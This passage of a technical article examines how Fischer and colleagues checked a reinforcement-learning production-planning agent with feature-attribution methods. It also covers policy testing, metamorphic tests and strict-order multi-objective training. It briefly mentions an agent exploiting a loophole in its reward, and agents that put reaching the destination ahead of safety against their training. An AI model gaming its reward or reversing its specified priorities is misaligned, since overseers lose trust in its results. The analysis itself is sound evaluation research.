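This order of suspicion puts the agent last, which protects a company from rebuilding a sound agent because of a poorly chosen background or a careless prediction. The need for new data in the second outcome is stronger than "preferably" implies, because a hypothesis rewritten to fit a set of scores will agree with them.

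The agent still needs checking after it goes into use, because demand, products and stock levels change. This is known as concept drift, and it means a prediction that was reasonable in one season may not be in the next. The procedure by Tchuente and colleagues repeats the robustness and validation steps at regular intervals, and Fischer and colleagues also call for continuous observation. Neither specifies an interval. A sensible minimum would be to repeat the check whenever the company retrains the agent or changes its product range.

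### Two hypotheses and the signs they predict

The criticality hypothesis and the setup-effort hypothesis each follow one part of the reward. Criticality also links the products, because another product's urgency should count against building this one. For any product X, the hypotheses predict the following:

| Feature with a high value | Expected effect on building X | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
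| Stock of X | Against | Criticality |
| Demand for X | For | Criticality |
| Stock of another product | For | Criticality |
| Demand for another product | Against | Criticality |
| X was the last product | For | Setup effort |

The researchers allow for two exceptions. If another product is critical, having just built X may count against building it again. If nothing is critical, the agent may keep building X despite high stock, to avoid a changeover. Both exceptions are realistic in a factory with conflicting goals, but they mean that either sign can count as agreement unless the examiner specifies beforehand which decisions are exceptions.

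Another expectation is that features of products the agent built should matter more than features of products it never built.

The researchers illustrate the setup-effort hypothesis with a table of four decisions in which the agent stayed with product 5. These decisions don't isolate the effect of setup effort, because product 5 was urgent throughout, with a criticality of 0.89 in the first decision and 0.73 in the last, so the criticality hypothesis also predicts that the agent would build it. A better example would be a decision in which the agent stays with its current product even though that product has no urgent demand and another has a little.

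### One week of decisions

The record of 103 decisions has 35 columns for the state and the action. (One of the paper's figure captions gives 113 decisions, which seems to be a slip.) The agent built product 5 more than five times as often as product 8, which was second with 13 lots. Products 1 and 7 followed, in that order. The agent never built the other four products, whose stock was mostly full.

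The agent made long runs of one product at a time. From the researchers' description, the order was 5, 8, 7, 5, 1, 5 and 8, and the last run of product 5 alone lasted 33 lots. The agent therefore changed products, giving up a saving in setup effort, only six times in the whole record. Any conclusion about when it does so rests on those six decisions and on what the network computed for its other decisions.

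Average demand roughly fits the production figures. On the normalised scale, net demand for the next 24 hours averaged 0.063 for product 5, 0.042 for product 8, 0.014 for product 7 and 0.003 for product 1. But the agent built product 1 more often than product 7, even though average demand for product 1 was only a fifth as high. This need not be a fault, because net demand falls as soon as the agent builds up stock. The averages therefore partly reflect the decisions they are supposed to predict, which makes such statistics a weak basis for a hypothesis about what the agent should have done.

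### The clearest case: product 5

Both methods largely agreed with the hypotheses for product 5, which has the most data. The DeepSHAP chart shows one point per decision for each feature. In it, having just built product 5, low stock of product 5, and high stock of products 1, 7 and 8 all favoured building product 5, while high demand for product 8 counted against it. A few points went the other way. For instance, having just built product 8 or product 1 usually counted against building product 5, but each of these features had two outliers.

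Input × Gradient gives a single number per feature, apparently an average over the recorded decisions. These are the ten largest for product 5, with the sign that the hypotheses predict:

| Feature | Score | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of product 5 | −0.17 | − |
| Stock of product 8 | 0.12 | + |
| Last product was 5 | 0.10 | + |
| Demand for product 5, rest of period | 0.08 | + |
| Stock of product 1 | 0.07 | + |
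| Stock of product 6 | −0.06 | + |
| Demand for product 8, next 24 hours | −0.05 | − |
| Demand for product 8, rest of period | −0.04 | − |
| Stock of product 3 | 0.03 | + |
| Stock of product 4 | −0.02 | + |

The five largest scores all have the right sign, and the sixth has the wrong one. Fischer and colleagues cite product 6 in their text as a case where high stock supported building product 5, but their table shows the opposite.

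Product 5's own 24-hour demand, the numerator of its criticality, is not among the ten largest scores, and the researchers do not mention it when they discuss DeepSHAP's results for product 5 in this week. Product 1's own demand is also missing from its list, and product 7's comes last, at 0.008. For these three products, the support for the criticality hypothesis comes almost entirely from stock. An agent that relied on stock levels and made little use of near-term demand could produce similar results.

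The method may be responsible, because Input × Gradient scores shrink with the feature's value, and the values for 24-hour demand are very small. For product 8, 24-hour demand scores only 0.048, but the feature averaged 0.042, which implies a gradient of roughly 1.1. So the network probably responds strongly to near-term demand for that product. For the other products, the gradients alone would help settle the question, and the researchers could easily have computed them.

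Even if every sign were correct, that would not show that the agent uses criticality as the designers defined it. The hypothesis makes separate predictions about demand and stock, so a policy that subtracts one from the other would satisfy it as well as a policy that divides them, and the two policies can rank products differently.

### Products 1, 7 and 8

Product 1 gave similar results to product 5. With both methods, low stock of product 1 and having just built it favoured building more. The two Input × Gradient scores were −0.10 and 0.08.

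The evidence for product 7 was thin. In DeepSHAP, high stock of product 7 counted against building it, as predicted, but low stock hardly counted in its favour. Not having just built product 7 also counted against it, but only one point showed the opposite effect. The researchers attribute this to the small number of lots. The Input × Gradient scores for product 7 were low. The largest was 0.07 for the stock of product 8, followed by −0.04 for product 7's own stock. The feature for having just built product 7 was not among the top ten, so this method did not support the setup-effort hypothesis.

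The results for product 8 are harder to judge. DeepSHAP associated low stock of product 8 with building it, and again showed the setup effect mainly in reverse, with few points for the case where the station had just built product 8. High demand for product 1 over the rest of the period favoured building product 8, which looks wrong, since demand for another product should count against it. The researchers explain that only the next 24 hours matter for criticality and that product 8 was probably the more urgent of the two. That could explain why the agent built product 8 despite the demand for product 1, but not why that demand would favour product 8.

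In the Input × Gradient results for product 8, the stock of product 8 scores −0.18 and the stock of product 5 scores 0.13. Both are slightly larger in magnitude than the two leading scores for product 5, which the researchers accept as confirmation, so the numbers don't support their view that the product 8 scores are too low for a firm conclusion. The feature for having just built product 8 is missing from the top ten, but having just built product 5 scores −0.06. That fits the setup-effort hypothesis, because switching from product 5 to product 8 requires a changeover.

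### Counting the signs

Fischer and colleagues judged the agreement by eye, product by product. Their published tables also allow a simple count, which they did not do, of how many of the ten largest Input × Gradient scores for each of the four products have the predicted sign. The count excludes the fill level of the whole buffer, since neither hypothesis covers it. It treats demand for the rest of the period like 24-hour demand, and having just built a different product as a reason against building the one being scored.

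| Product to build | Correct signs, features of products 1, 5, 7 and 8 | Correct signs, features of products 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 25 of 26 | 6 of 12 |

For the four products that the agent built, every sign is correct except the one for product 7's own demand over the rest of the period, which has a score of −0.008. For the four products it never built, half the signs are correct, as expected by chance. There was no demand for products 3, 4 and 6 and almost none for product 2, so their stock was irrelevant to the choice of which product to build, and training probably did little to shape how the network responds to it.

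The count supports the two hypotheses more strongly than the researchers' own summary of Input × Gradient does, especially for product 8.

The count does not justify a precise probability, though. If the explained output is a probability, anything that makes product 5 more likely must make the other products less likely in total, so one correct sign often makes another more likely. Ten scores per product also leave out 23 of the 33 features.

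The evidence for the expectation about size was less consistent. The researchers tested it by explaining the four actions that the agent never took. DeepSHAP gave most features scores near zero for these actions. Input × Gradient did the same for products 2, 4 and 6, where every score was below 0.0001. For product 3, however, it gave the feature for having just built product 1 a score of −0.07, about as much as the largest score for product 7, which the agent did build. So for product 3, the researchers accept the expectation on the evidence of DeepSHAP alone.

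### A second week with different products

To see whether the results carry over, the researchers repeated the analysis on week 42 of real production. That week the agent built 37 lots of product 4, 30 of product 5, and nothing else. It had built no product 4 in the first record, so this was a real change of conditions.

The DeepSHAP results again mostly matched the hypotheses. For product 5, every pattern the researchers describe has the expected direction, including the effect of its own 24-hour demand, which they did not mention for the first week. For product 4, having just built it favoured building it again, apart from one outlier. But the effect of its own stock was unclear, and high stock seemed to favour building more, which contradicts the criticality hypothesis. The researchers attribute this to setup effort, because 36 of the 37 lots ran without interruption and there was hardly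 any demand for other products. They may well be right, but they applied this exception after seeing the result.

The researchers report that Input × Gradient did not support the hypotheses in this week. They point to conflicting scores for the stock of products 2 and 7, and attribute the result to the agent taking only two different actions. The published scores suggest a more specific problem. For product 5, eight of the nine scores that the hypotheses cover have the right sign. For product 4, the largest score is about four billionths, so the signs mean very little. A network that is almost certain of its choice can produce such tiny gradients, because small changes in the input barely affect the output. If that happened here, the method failed on the decisions the agent was most certain about, and the result is not evidence against the hypotheses.

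The researchers conclude that DeepSHAP suited the case better. One good reason they give is that its charts show high and low values of a feature separately, which a single average cannot do. They also note that DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses more often, but this is a poor reason to prefer it. If the hypotheses are there to test the agent, picking the method that agrees with them most often makes any agent more likely to pass. The choice should depend on how accurately each method reflects the network, which requires a separate measurement.

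### The limits of the study

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also report that the rebuilt network differed from the original in five cases in the first week and two in the second. Five out of 103 is a small share, but the record contains only six changeovers. If the differences occurred mainly at changeovers, the scores would misrepresent the decisions in which the agent ranked its goals. The differences also need an explanation, because a correct copy of the weights should give identical outputs. The cause may be harmless, such as the original agent drawing its actions at random from the network's probabilities, or the action mask blocking the product that the rebuilt network preferred. An error in copying the weights would be a more serious problem.

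They also had no rule for deciding when a deviation from a hypothesis is significant, and they suggest developing one modelled on statistical hypothesis tests. Without such a rule, the examiner has to judge how many outliers are too many and which scores are too low to count. In the treatment of product 8, for example, similar scores count as confirmation for one product and as too low for another. Even a crude rule would help, such as fixing in advance a list of features, their predicted signs and the minimum number of signs that must be correct.

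The researchers did not study whether the explanations helped production planners, though they call for such studies. They also note that people prefer explanations that fit their view of the world. This is a particular risk for this workflow because, when a check succeeds, the experts' own expectations become the explanation of the agent. Experts are likely to find that explanation convincing whether or not it is accurate.

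The last limit they state is that the explanation methods are primarily correlational and can't provide evidence of causal effects. This is too modest in one respect, because a gradient describes how the network's output responds to a small change in an input, which is a causal fact about the network. But neither method can show why training produced this response or what would happen on the factory floor if the agent behaved differently, and an explanation in terms of objectives needs both.

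All of this comes from one agent at one company over two weeks. Fischer and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in August 2024 and revised it eleven days later. They say nobody has yet tried the workflow in other kinds of production, such as the chemical industry.

Semiconductor manufacturing would be a demanding setting for this test. Stöckermann (2025) trains agents for dispatching, or choosing which lot a machine should process next, in factories where tools break down at random. On data from a real plant, the method reduced tardiness by up to 4 per cent and raised throughput by up to 1 per cent. On two simpler open-source factory models, it reduced tardiness by double-digit percentages. These figures measure results, not which inputs led the agents to their decisions. To investigate that, an examiner would have to write new hypotheses, because the goals are different. For example,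 a lot that is running late should presumably gain priority, but the examiner would also need to predict what the agent should do when finishing that lot on time lowers the whole plant's output.

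## When does a mismatch show a logical fault in the agent?

Fischer and colleagues name one result that would make them suspect a logical fault, which is a defect in how the agent decides. If the agent builds a product and none of the features for that product's demand or stock seem to matter, there "might be an underlying logical issue". A sound agent can also produce this result, although it is hard to see why it would build product 8 for reasons unrelated to product 8. The result can also be absent when an agent is badly faulty.

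### A sound agent that fails the test

Suppose a factory makes only two products, A and B, with equal demand, and the right rule is to build whichever has less stock. The agent's inputs are the stock of A (a), the stock of B (b) and the fill level of the whole buffer (f). One network scores "build A" as b − a, and another scores it as 2b − f. Because f = a + b, the two scores are equal in every state that can occur. For instance, both are 0.3 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.4.

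The network that computes 2b − f never uses the stock of A, so Input × Gradient gives that feature a score of zero and credits the correlated features instead. SHAP does the same if it fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. Demand also scores zero. Every decision to build A would therefore look suspicious, although this agent behaves exactly like one that compares the two stocks directly.

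The features of the real factory overlap similarly, since both demand figures already subtract the stock and the fill level combines the stocks of all products. Fischer and colleagues suspect that dependence between features caused a few unrealistic points in their DeepSHAP charts. An examiner can guard against this by changing correlated features together, as they would change in the factory, and running the network again. In the example, raising the stock of A by 0.1 also raises the fill level by 0.1, and the score for building A then falls by 0.1 in both networks.

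The 2b − f network is sound only in the states the factory currently produces. If the company starts storing a third product in the same buffer, f rises for reasons unrelated to A, and the agent builds too little of A.

The criterion also misses obvious faults because it covers whether a feature matters but not in which direction. An agent that always builds the product with the most stock would get high scores for stock and raise no suspicion. Predicting the sign of each feature's effect would expose this fault.

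### Where a mismatch can come from

Early in their paper, Fischer and colleagues write that a mismatch means "we have detected an error", to be resolved by revising the AI system or adding context. The validity check they propose later is more careful, and rightly so. A prediction about feature scores depends on several assumptions at once, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which. Philosophers of science know this as the Duhem–Quine problem. For a production agent, there are five main suspects:

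| Source of the mismatch | What may have happened | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt network | The copy computes something different from the factory's agent | Run both on the same states and compare the scores for all eight products |
| Explanation | The background, the method or correlated features distort the scores | Change the feature, rerun the network and see whether the output moves as predicted |
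| Data | The record has too few relevant decisions, or a column is mislabelled | Count the relevant decisions, check that the states are possible, repeat on new weeks |
| Hypothesis | The experts overlooked a good reason for the decision | Simulate the decision they expected and compare the results |
| Agent | The policy decides badly | Find a decision that leads to a better result |

Checking the rebuilt network first makes sense because the comparison takes minutes, and if the copy is wrong, every later step examines the wrong policy. Comparing only the chosen products is not enough. In the factory case, the two networks disagreed on five of 103 choices, but they could also have reached some of the 98 matching choices in quite different ways.

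Ruling out the first four sources doesn't prove that the agent is at fault, since the examiner may have missed something. The last row therefore requires the examiner to show that a different decision would have worked out better.

### How a faulty agent can pass

The check can also wrongly reassure a company about an agent that doesn't have the intended goals. In the factory case, this risk is clearest with the feature for the last product built. An examiner can use one hypothesis to explain a positive score as saving setup effort and the other to explain a negative score as avoiding idle time, so no score could count against the agent.

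Specifying the exceptions beforehand would help, but the reward formula allows a stricter prediction. If two states differ only in which product the station built last, having just built X can only make X more attractive, because building it again saves a changeover. This holds provided that switching directly between two products never takes more effort than switching via a third. Another product may be urgent enough to outweigh the saving, but that urgency depends on the product's own demand and stock, which are the same in both states. So if an examiner changes only the last-product feature to X and the agent becomes less likely to build X, the mismatch is real, however urgent the other products are.

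The researchers sometimes also compared the scores with what the agent had done instead of what it should have done. For product 1, DeepSHAP showed that having just built product 5 favoured switching to product 1. This seems to contradict the setup-effort hypothesis, because the switch requires a changeover. They accepted the score because product 1 only ever followed product 5 in the record. Any accurate explanation of a policy will fit the decisions that the policy made, so this kind of agreement is no evidence that the decisions were good. (The switch from 5 to 1 may be an easy one, which would be a better defence, but the paper gives no setup efforts.)

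The hypotheses they wrote after looking at the record have a similar weakness. After seeing that the agent had not built the products with full stock, they predicted that high stock would count against building a product.

The four decisions meant to show the agent saving setups are ambiguous, because product 5 was urgent and the published table omits the criticality of the other seven products. If another product was more urgent, the agent probably stayed with product 5 to save a changeover. Otherwise, an agent that ignored setup effort would have made the same decisions.

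### A rival rule with the same signs

An agent can also match every predicted sign while following a different rule. The intended rule is to build the product with the highest criticality, which is demand divided by stock duration. The agent might instead refill whatever runs out first, based only on stock duration.

| Product | Net demand, next 24 hours | Stock duration | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
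| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

The agent builds A, whose stock runs out first, under the rival rule, but builds B under the intended rule. Both rules favour building a product when its own stock is low or the other product's stock is high. An examiner might notice that demand has no influence under the rival rule, but a small change to the rule hides this. If the agent scores each product by 0.1 × demand − duration, A gets −0.095 and B gets −0.176, so it still builds A. The influence of demand is now positive and that of stock is negative, as predicted.

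This possibility matters for the factory case because most of the support for the criticality hypothesis came from stock. The switch to product 8 that Fischer and colleagues tabulate fits both rules, since product 8 had more demand and less stock than product 5. An examiner should search the record or the simulation for states where the product that runs out first is not the most critical one, because a handful of decisions in those states would tell the rules apart better than another chart of signs.

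The rival rule is a fault by the standard of the reward, but it can still be better at limiting idle time. In the earlier example, building the most critical product first left a station waiting for a product with only 40 minutes of stock.

### What a match or a mismatch is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change the examiner's opinion:

P(fault | match) = P(match | fault) · P(fault) / P(match)

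Suppose that 10 per cent of agents like this one have a fault and that a sound agent matches the hypotheses 90 per cent of the time. The value of the test then depends on how often faulty agents also match.

| Faulty agents that match | Probability of a fault after a match | Probability of a fault after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |

If faulty agents match 60 per cent of the time, a match lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 to 6.9 per cent, which is little reassurance for the work involved. If faulty agents rarely match, a match lowers it to 1.2 per cent. If the hypotheses accept either sign, every agent matches and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

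The last column gives the probability that an agent is faulty if it shows a mismatch. Even with the more demanding test, this probability is only 50 per cent, because sound agents are nine times as common as faulty ones and one in ten sound agents fails the test. If better checks of the explanation, data and network raised the match rate of sound agents to 99 per cent, the probability would rise to 91 per cent. An examiner who wants to show that an agent is faulty should therefore reduce false alarms first.

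Repeating a weak test adds almost no evidence, because an agent that follows the rival rule in one week will probably follow it in the next. If the two tests were independent and 60 per cent of faulty agents passed each one, two matches would lower the probability that the agent is faulty to 4.7 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and an examiner can estimate the real ones only by running the check on agents with known faults. One convenient example is a copy of the factory's agent saved at the end of the second training stage. The weight on setup effort was zero in the first two stages, so training never gave that copy a reason to avoid changeovers. If the check also confirms the setup-effort hypothesis for that copy, the hypothesis can't be used to detect a missing setup objective.

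### When nobody knows the right decision

In software testing, a test oracle is a source that testers use to determine the correct result, such as a hand calculation for a payroll program. The lack of such a source is called the oracle problem. Production agents present this problem because planners can rarely say for certain which product is best to build next. A week of 103 decisions among eight products allows about 10⁹³ sequences before the action mask removes some of them.

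One way to avoid this problem is to judge the result instead of the decision. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts a policy from a chosen state with fixed random numbers, records everything that follows, and applies a pass-or-fail criterion to the record. For the factory, a run could fail if any final-assembly station has to wait.

Some failures are unavoidable. Suppose that products A and B go to different stations, the stock of A lasts 10 minutes and that of B lasts 30, and each lot takes 25 minutes to build. Building A first leaves A's station idle for 15 minutes and B's for 20, or 35 minutes in total. Building B first keeps B's station running but leaves A's idle for 40 minutes. Any agent would fail here, so the failure alone is not evidence of a logical fault.

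Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, solve this problem with a definition. A state s is a bug in a policy π if some other policy would do better from there:

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

V^π(s) is the result the policy achieves from state s, and V*(s) is the best result any policy could achieve from s. In the example, an agent has no bug if it builds A first, but building B first is a bug with a gap of 5 minutes between these values. A company can measure success by idle time itself instead of the reward used in training, which avoids the criticality proxy.

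By this definition, the bug is a property of the state, and the agent's next decision from that state may be good. Steinmetz and colleagues chose this deliberately because decisions can be harmless individually but harmful together. They describe two neighbouring states, each one step from the goal. Moving from one to the other carries no penalty, and each such move is part of some optimal plan, but a policy that always makes that move goes back and forth forever. An examiner who explains one decision at a time, as in the factory case, could approve every move.

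Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding the optimal plan, and companies train agents mostly where optimal planning takes too long. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use partial oracles, which can confirm some bugs but never show that an agent has none. They also proved that a tester who has only bounds on the best possible result always has to find a plan that beats the agent's.

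One of their oracles, Lookahead, tries every sequence of up to two actions, lets the policy continue from there, and reports a bug if the result improves. They tested neural-network policies on standard planning problems. In the Satellite problems, Lookahead found a better plan than the policy's for 70.5 per cent of the test states that the policy could solve. In Scanalyzer, the policy had solved all 50 benchmark problems, but avoidable failures made up 28.5 per cent of the test states when the search favoured states where the policy did badly, and 4 per cent without that bias. A perfect benchmark record can therefore hide avoidable failures, but these two percentages don't predict failure rates in normal use because they come from altered starting states.

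This method would suit the factory well. For each of the 103 recorded decisions, an examiner could try all eight products, let the agent make the remaining decisions, and compare idle time and setup effort at the end of the week. This takes at most 824 simulated runs, because processing times do not vary and each choice needs only one run. If a different product leads to less idle time, the examiner has found a fault without using feature scores. If none does, the agent may still be at fault, since a better plan may require several changes at once.

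Later work builds on the same definition. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the testing from cost to safety in environments where an action can have several outcomes. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to fix faulty decisions once they are detected, for policies made of many decision trees. If engineers can model the whole environment formally, they can use a model checker, a program that analyses such a model exhaustively. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses one to rank the available actions in each state, then tests explanations written by language models against that ranking. This makes it possible to determine whether a claim such as "this action was suboptimal" is true. The full factory is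 probably too large for this method, but a version with two or three products might be small enough.

### Comparing two situations

Testers can also avoid the oracle problem through metamorphic testing, in which they predict how two results should relate. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers. The program should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), and a tester can check this without knowing the sum.

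*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies the idea to agents by expressing domain knowledge as relations between states and actions. For the factory, one relation could be that less stock of a product never makes the agent less likely to build it. This restates the criticality hypothesis as a test of the network's behavior that doesn't depend on an explanation method. When examiners lower the stock, they also have to raise the net demand and lower the buffer's fill level, or the network receives an impossible state.

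Relations between actions still require the tester to know how decisions should change. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that requires knowing only which of two situations is easier. If a policy succeeds in the harder situation but fails in the easier one, it has a bug, because a solution to the easier one must exist. In the paper's Highway game, for example, an agent steers a car through traffic. Removing another car can only make the task easier, so an agent that crashes after the removal but not before it has made an avoidable mistake.

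In Highway, the only game small enough for an exact count of the bugs, this method found 553.2 of 588.7 on average, or 94 per cent, in an agent described as well trained. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, at least half of the failures in the test states were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a bug would have wrongly blamed the agent for those. These are simple games with a clear failure condition. A factory would have to define one, such as more than a minute of idle time.

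Choosing an easier situation also takes care in a factory. Extra stock can make a situation harder, because buffer space is limited and more units of one product can leave no room for another. A larger buffer with the same contents is safer, since any plan that worked before still works. Delaying the final-assembly schedule would also be safer. Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes, because an agent that handles a hard situation well will rarely fail in a much easier one.

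In classical planning, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) presents a way to generate such comparisons automatically. But as *Gimitest* (2026) points out, satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, an agent that always builds product 5 satisfies the stock relation because its choice never changes.

### When the agent's decision beats the expert's

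A decision that contradicts an expert meets the definition of a bug only if another decision would have led to a better result. Suppose the planners expect product 8 and the agent builds product 5. The examiner can simulate both choices. If product 5 leads to less idle time, the planners' hypothesis needs correcting, not the agent.

Rules that seem sensible can flag good decisions as faults. Eniser and colleagues tested the rule that an agent should not change its decision when a situation becomes easier. The original decision will still work, but a different one may work just as well, so the rule can raise false alarms. It also missed many real faults. Counting only its correct reports, the rule found 40.3 bugs on average in one version of the Highway test, compared with 71.2 for the researchers' own method.

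A production agent may surprise the experts by building a less critical product and still be right, because that product's stock is about to run out. A company that trained its agent to avoid such surprises would lose some of what it wanted from reinforcement learning, which is finding plans that people miss.

This defence of the agent has limits. The simulation has to cover the rest of the planning period, because a choice that looks better for three hours can cause a shortage later. The comparison must use the stated objectives and not the reward, since an agent that has found a loophole in the reward will look better when judged by it. Planners may also object for a reason that the simulation leaves out, such as maintenance due on one of the stations. One good result doesn't show that the agent weighs its goals correctly, because the rival rule also makes the better choice in some states.

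### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the complaint that prompted the factory hypotheses. They criticize untested claims and persuasive pictures, as well as a lack of measurement and the failure to check whether explanations help people. They accept intuition as a source of ideas, provided that researchers turn each idea into a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

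Leavitt and Morcos's strongest evidence comes from saliency maps. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using the network. People pay attention to outlines, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they reflected the network. In two other studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite, saliency maps helped people predict a network's answers only weakly or not at all.

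The factory check needs a similar control. An examiner could run the whole procedure on a network with random weights and count how many predicted signs are correct. About half should be, so the real agent's result of 25 out of 26 for the products it built would probably be clearly higher. The copy without a setup objective is a harder and more useful control.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. They begin with the claim that neurons selective for one feature are the "foundation" of a network's function, which nobody can refute because "foundation" has no clear meaning. They end with two competing claims about how much accuracy the network loses when researchers switch off particular neurons or patterns of activity. The same steps work for criticality:

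| Strength | Hypothesis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Criticality is central to the agent's decisions. | "Central" could mean anything. |
| Weak | Demand or stock will have high scores. | Almost any agent would pass, including one with the wrong signs. |
| Average | If product 8's stock falls and its net demand rises to match, the agent becomes more likely to build it. | The rival rule passes too. |
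| Strong | Where the product that runs out first is not the most critical, the agent builds the most critical one in at least 18 of 20 states. If it goes by stock alone, it builds the one that runs out first. | It tests the reward and not idle time. |

The remaining weakness is easy to fix by testing the agent only in states where a simulation shows that building the most critical product causes less idle time. An agent that fails in those states has a fault by the company's own standard.

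A strong hypothesis about setup effort could predict that, in 20 states where products 5 and 8 are both in demand, changing the last product from 5 to 8 makes the agent less likely to build product 5 in at least 18 of them. If setup effort plays no role, the agent's choice should hardly change.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cautions that experiments on a network's internal parts often fall short of this ideal. To guide repairs, a claim needs a stable part to intervene on, a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success or failure. An examiner of a factory agent has an advantage because the agent's inputs are stable and have known meanings.

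The examiner should write down the hypotheses, the states and the pass mark before computing any scores. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents it as a model for research on explaining AI. The paper also points to corrections for multiple comparisons. These matter here because 33 features and eight products give 264 scores per method, and some will have the wrong sign by chance.

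Even a short list needs such a correction. Suppose an examiner tests ten predictions, and a sound agent has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each one. About 40 per cent of sound agents will fail at least one prediction, but only about 1 per cent will fail three or more, so three failures would be a reasonable threshold for starting an investigation. Real predictions about one network are not independent, so the company should adjust the threshold by running the same ten tests on several agents it already knows are sound.

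## How can the weight an agent gives to each objective be measured?

Matching signs can show that an agent responds to both idle time and setup effort, but not how much of one it accepts to reduce the other. An examiner has to measure that exchange rate and compare it with the one the designers intended. This assumes that the designers intended a rate, which is unclear because Fischer and colleagues describe the factory's priority both as a weighted sum and as a strict order.

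### A strict order has no rate of exchange

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for an hour of idle time and 1 point for a setup. One plan has an idle hour and no setups, and another has eleven setups and no idle time. Under the weighted sum, the first plan is better because its penalty is 10 points rather than 11. Under a strict order that puts idle time first, the second plan is better no matter how many setups it has.

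With a large enough weight on idle time, a weighted sum can rank plans just as a strict order that puts idle time first does. For example, the setup effort of Müller and colleagues' plans with lots of 20 units differed by at most 92. If idle time comes in whole seconds and each idle second counts as more than 92 units of setup effort, the two methods would rank any two plans in this range the same way.

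When outcomes are uncertain, no weight on idle time is large enough to reproduce a strict order that puts avoiding idle time ahead of saving setups. For example, a policy might save one setup at a one-in-a-million risk of an idle hour. The strict order ranks this policy as worse, but the weighted sum ranks it as better unless an idle hour has more than a million times the weight of a setup. Even with a weight that large, the weighted sum would favor the policy if the risk were small enough.

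Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of objectives, that combination must be a weighted sum. So except in degenerate cases, such as two objectives that always agree, no single reward function can express a strict order of priority among objectives or a threshold rule such as "keep idle time under 100 seconds, then minimise setup effort".

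Skalse and Abate also point out that any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function, so designers could still, in principle, find a formula whose best policy follows the strict order. They consider this of little practical use because training usually ends with an imperfect policy, so the formula has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well.

A strict order is also more extreme than it sounds, because an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). Many companies that ask for a strict order probably want a high weight or a threshold instead, since few would accept a thousand changeovers to avoid one second of waiting.

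### Training an agent on a strict order

Designers who want a strict order of priority among objectives can train for it directly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents agents that learn a separate value estimate for each objective. Q₁ is the future reward the agent expects on the first objective after a given action, and Q₂ is the same for the second. The agent discards every action whose Q₁ is more than a tolerance τ below the best one, then takes the remaining action with the highest Q₂.

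| Product to build | Q₁ (idle time) | Q₂ (setup effort) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −2 |

In this invented example, with τ = 0.2, the agent discards product 5 and builds product 7, which needs less setup effort than product 8. With τ = 0.05, it builds product 8. Some tolerance is necessary because two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without it the second objective would hardly ever affect the choice.

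The tolerance τ lets the agent give up some of the first objective at each step, and these losses add up over time. Skalse and colleagues prove that the finished policy's return on the first objective falls short of the best possible by at most τ / (1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.99 and τ is 0.2. They also prove that the agent learns the exact strict order if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, but designers usually can't know that difference in advance. The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

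Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective and, more slowly, the second, and applies a penalty whenever the first falls below the level already reached. The weight of this penalty grows as long as the shortfall lasts. The algorithm therefore always follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights change during training.

The researchers tested three of these algorithms on simulated tasks in which safety came first and performance second. In a grid with unsafe squares, two of them earned the most reward of all the methods compared and were about as safe as most of the others. The third was the safest but earned no reward. In another task, the agent drives a car through a busy intersection. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet all of them learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination.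 The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, but an observer would conclude that these agents put arriving first and safety second, the opposite of what their training specified. A company that trains an agent to follow a strict order of objectives therefore still has to check whether the agent follows it.

More recently, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, try to make such training easier. They criticise earlier methods for needing thresholds that designers must tune to the scale of the reward. Their method removes from each training step the part that would harm a more important objective. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and idle time matters more than setup effort. Moving the numbers in the direction (1, 0) reduces idle time fastest, and moving them in the direction (−1, 2) reduces setup effort fastest. The second direction would increase idle time, so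 the method removes the −1 and moves in the direction (0, 2). This still reduces setup effort and, for a small enough step, leaves idle time practically unchanged. The researchers report better results than two earlier strict-order methods, but only in two-dimensional navigation tasks.

### The weight in the formula and the weight in the agent

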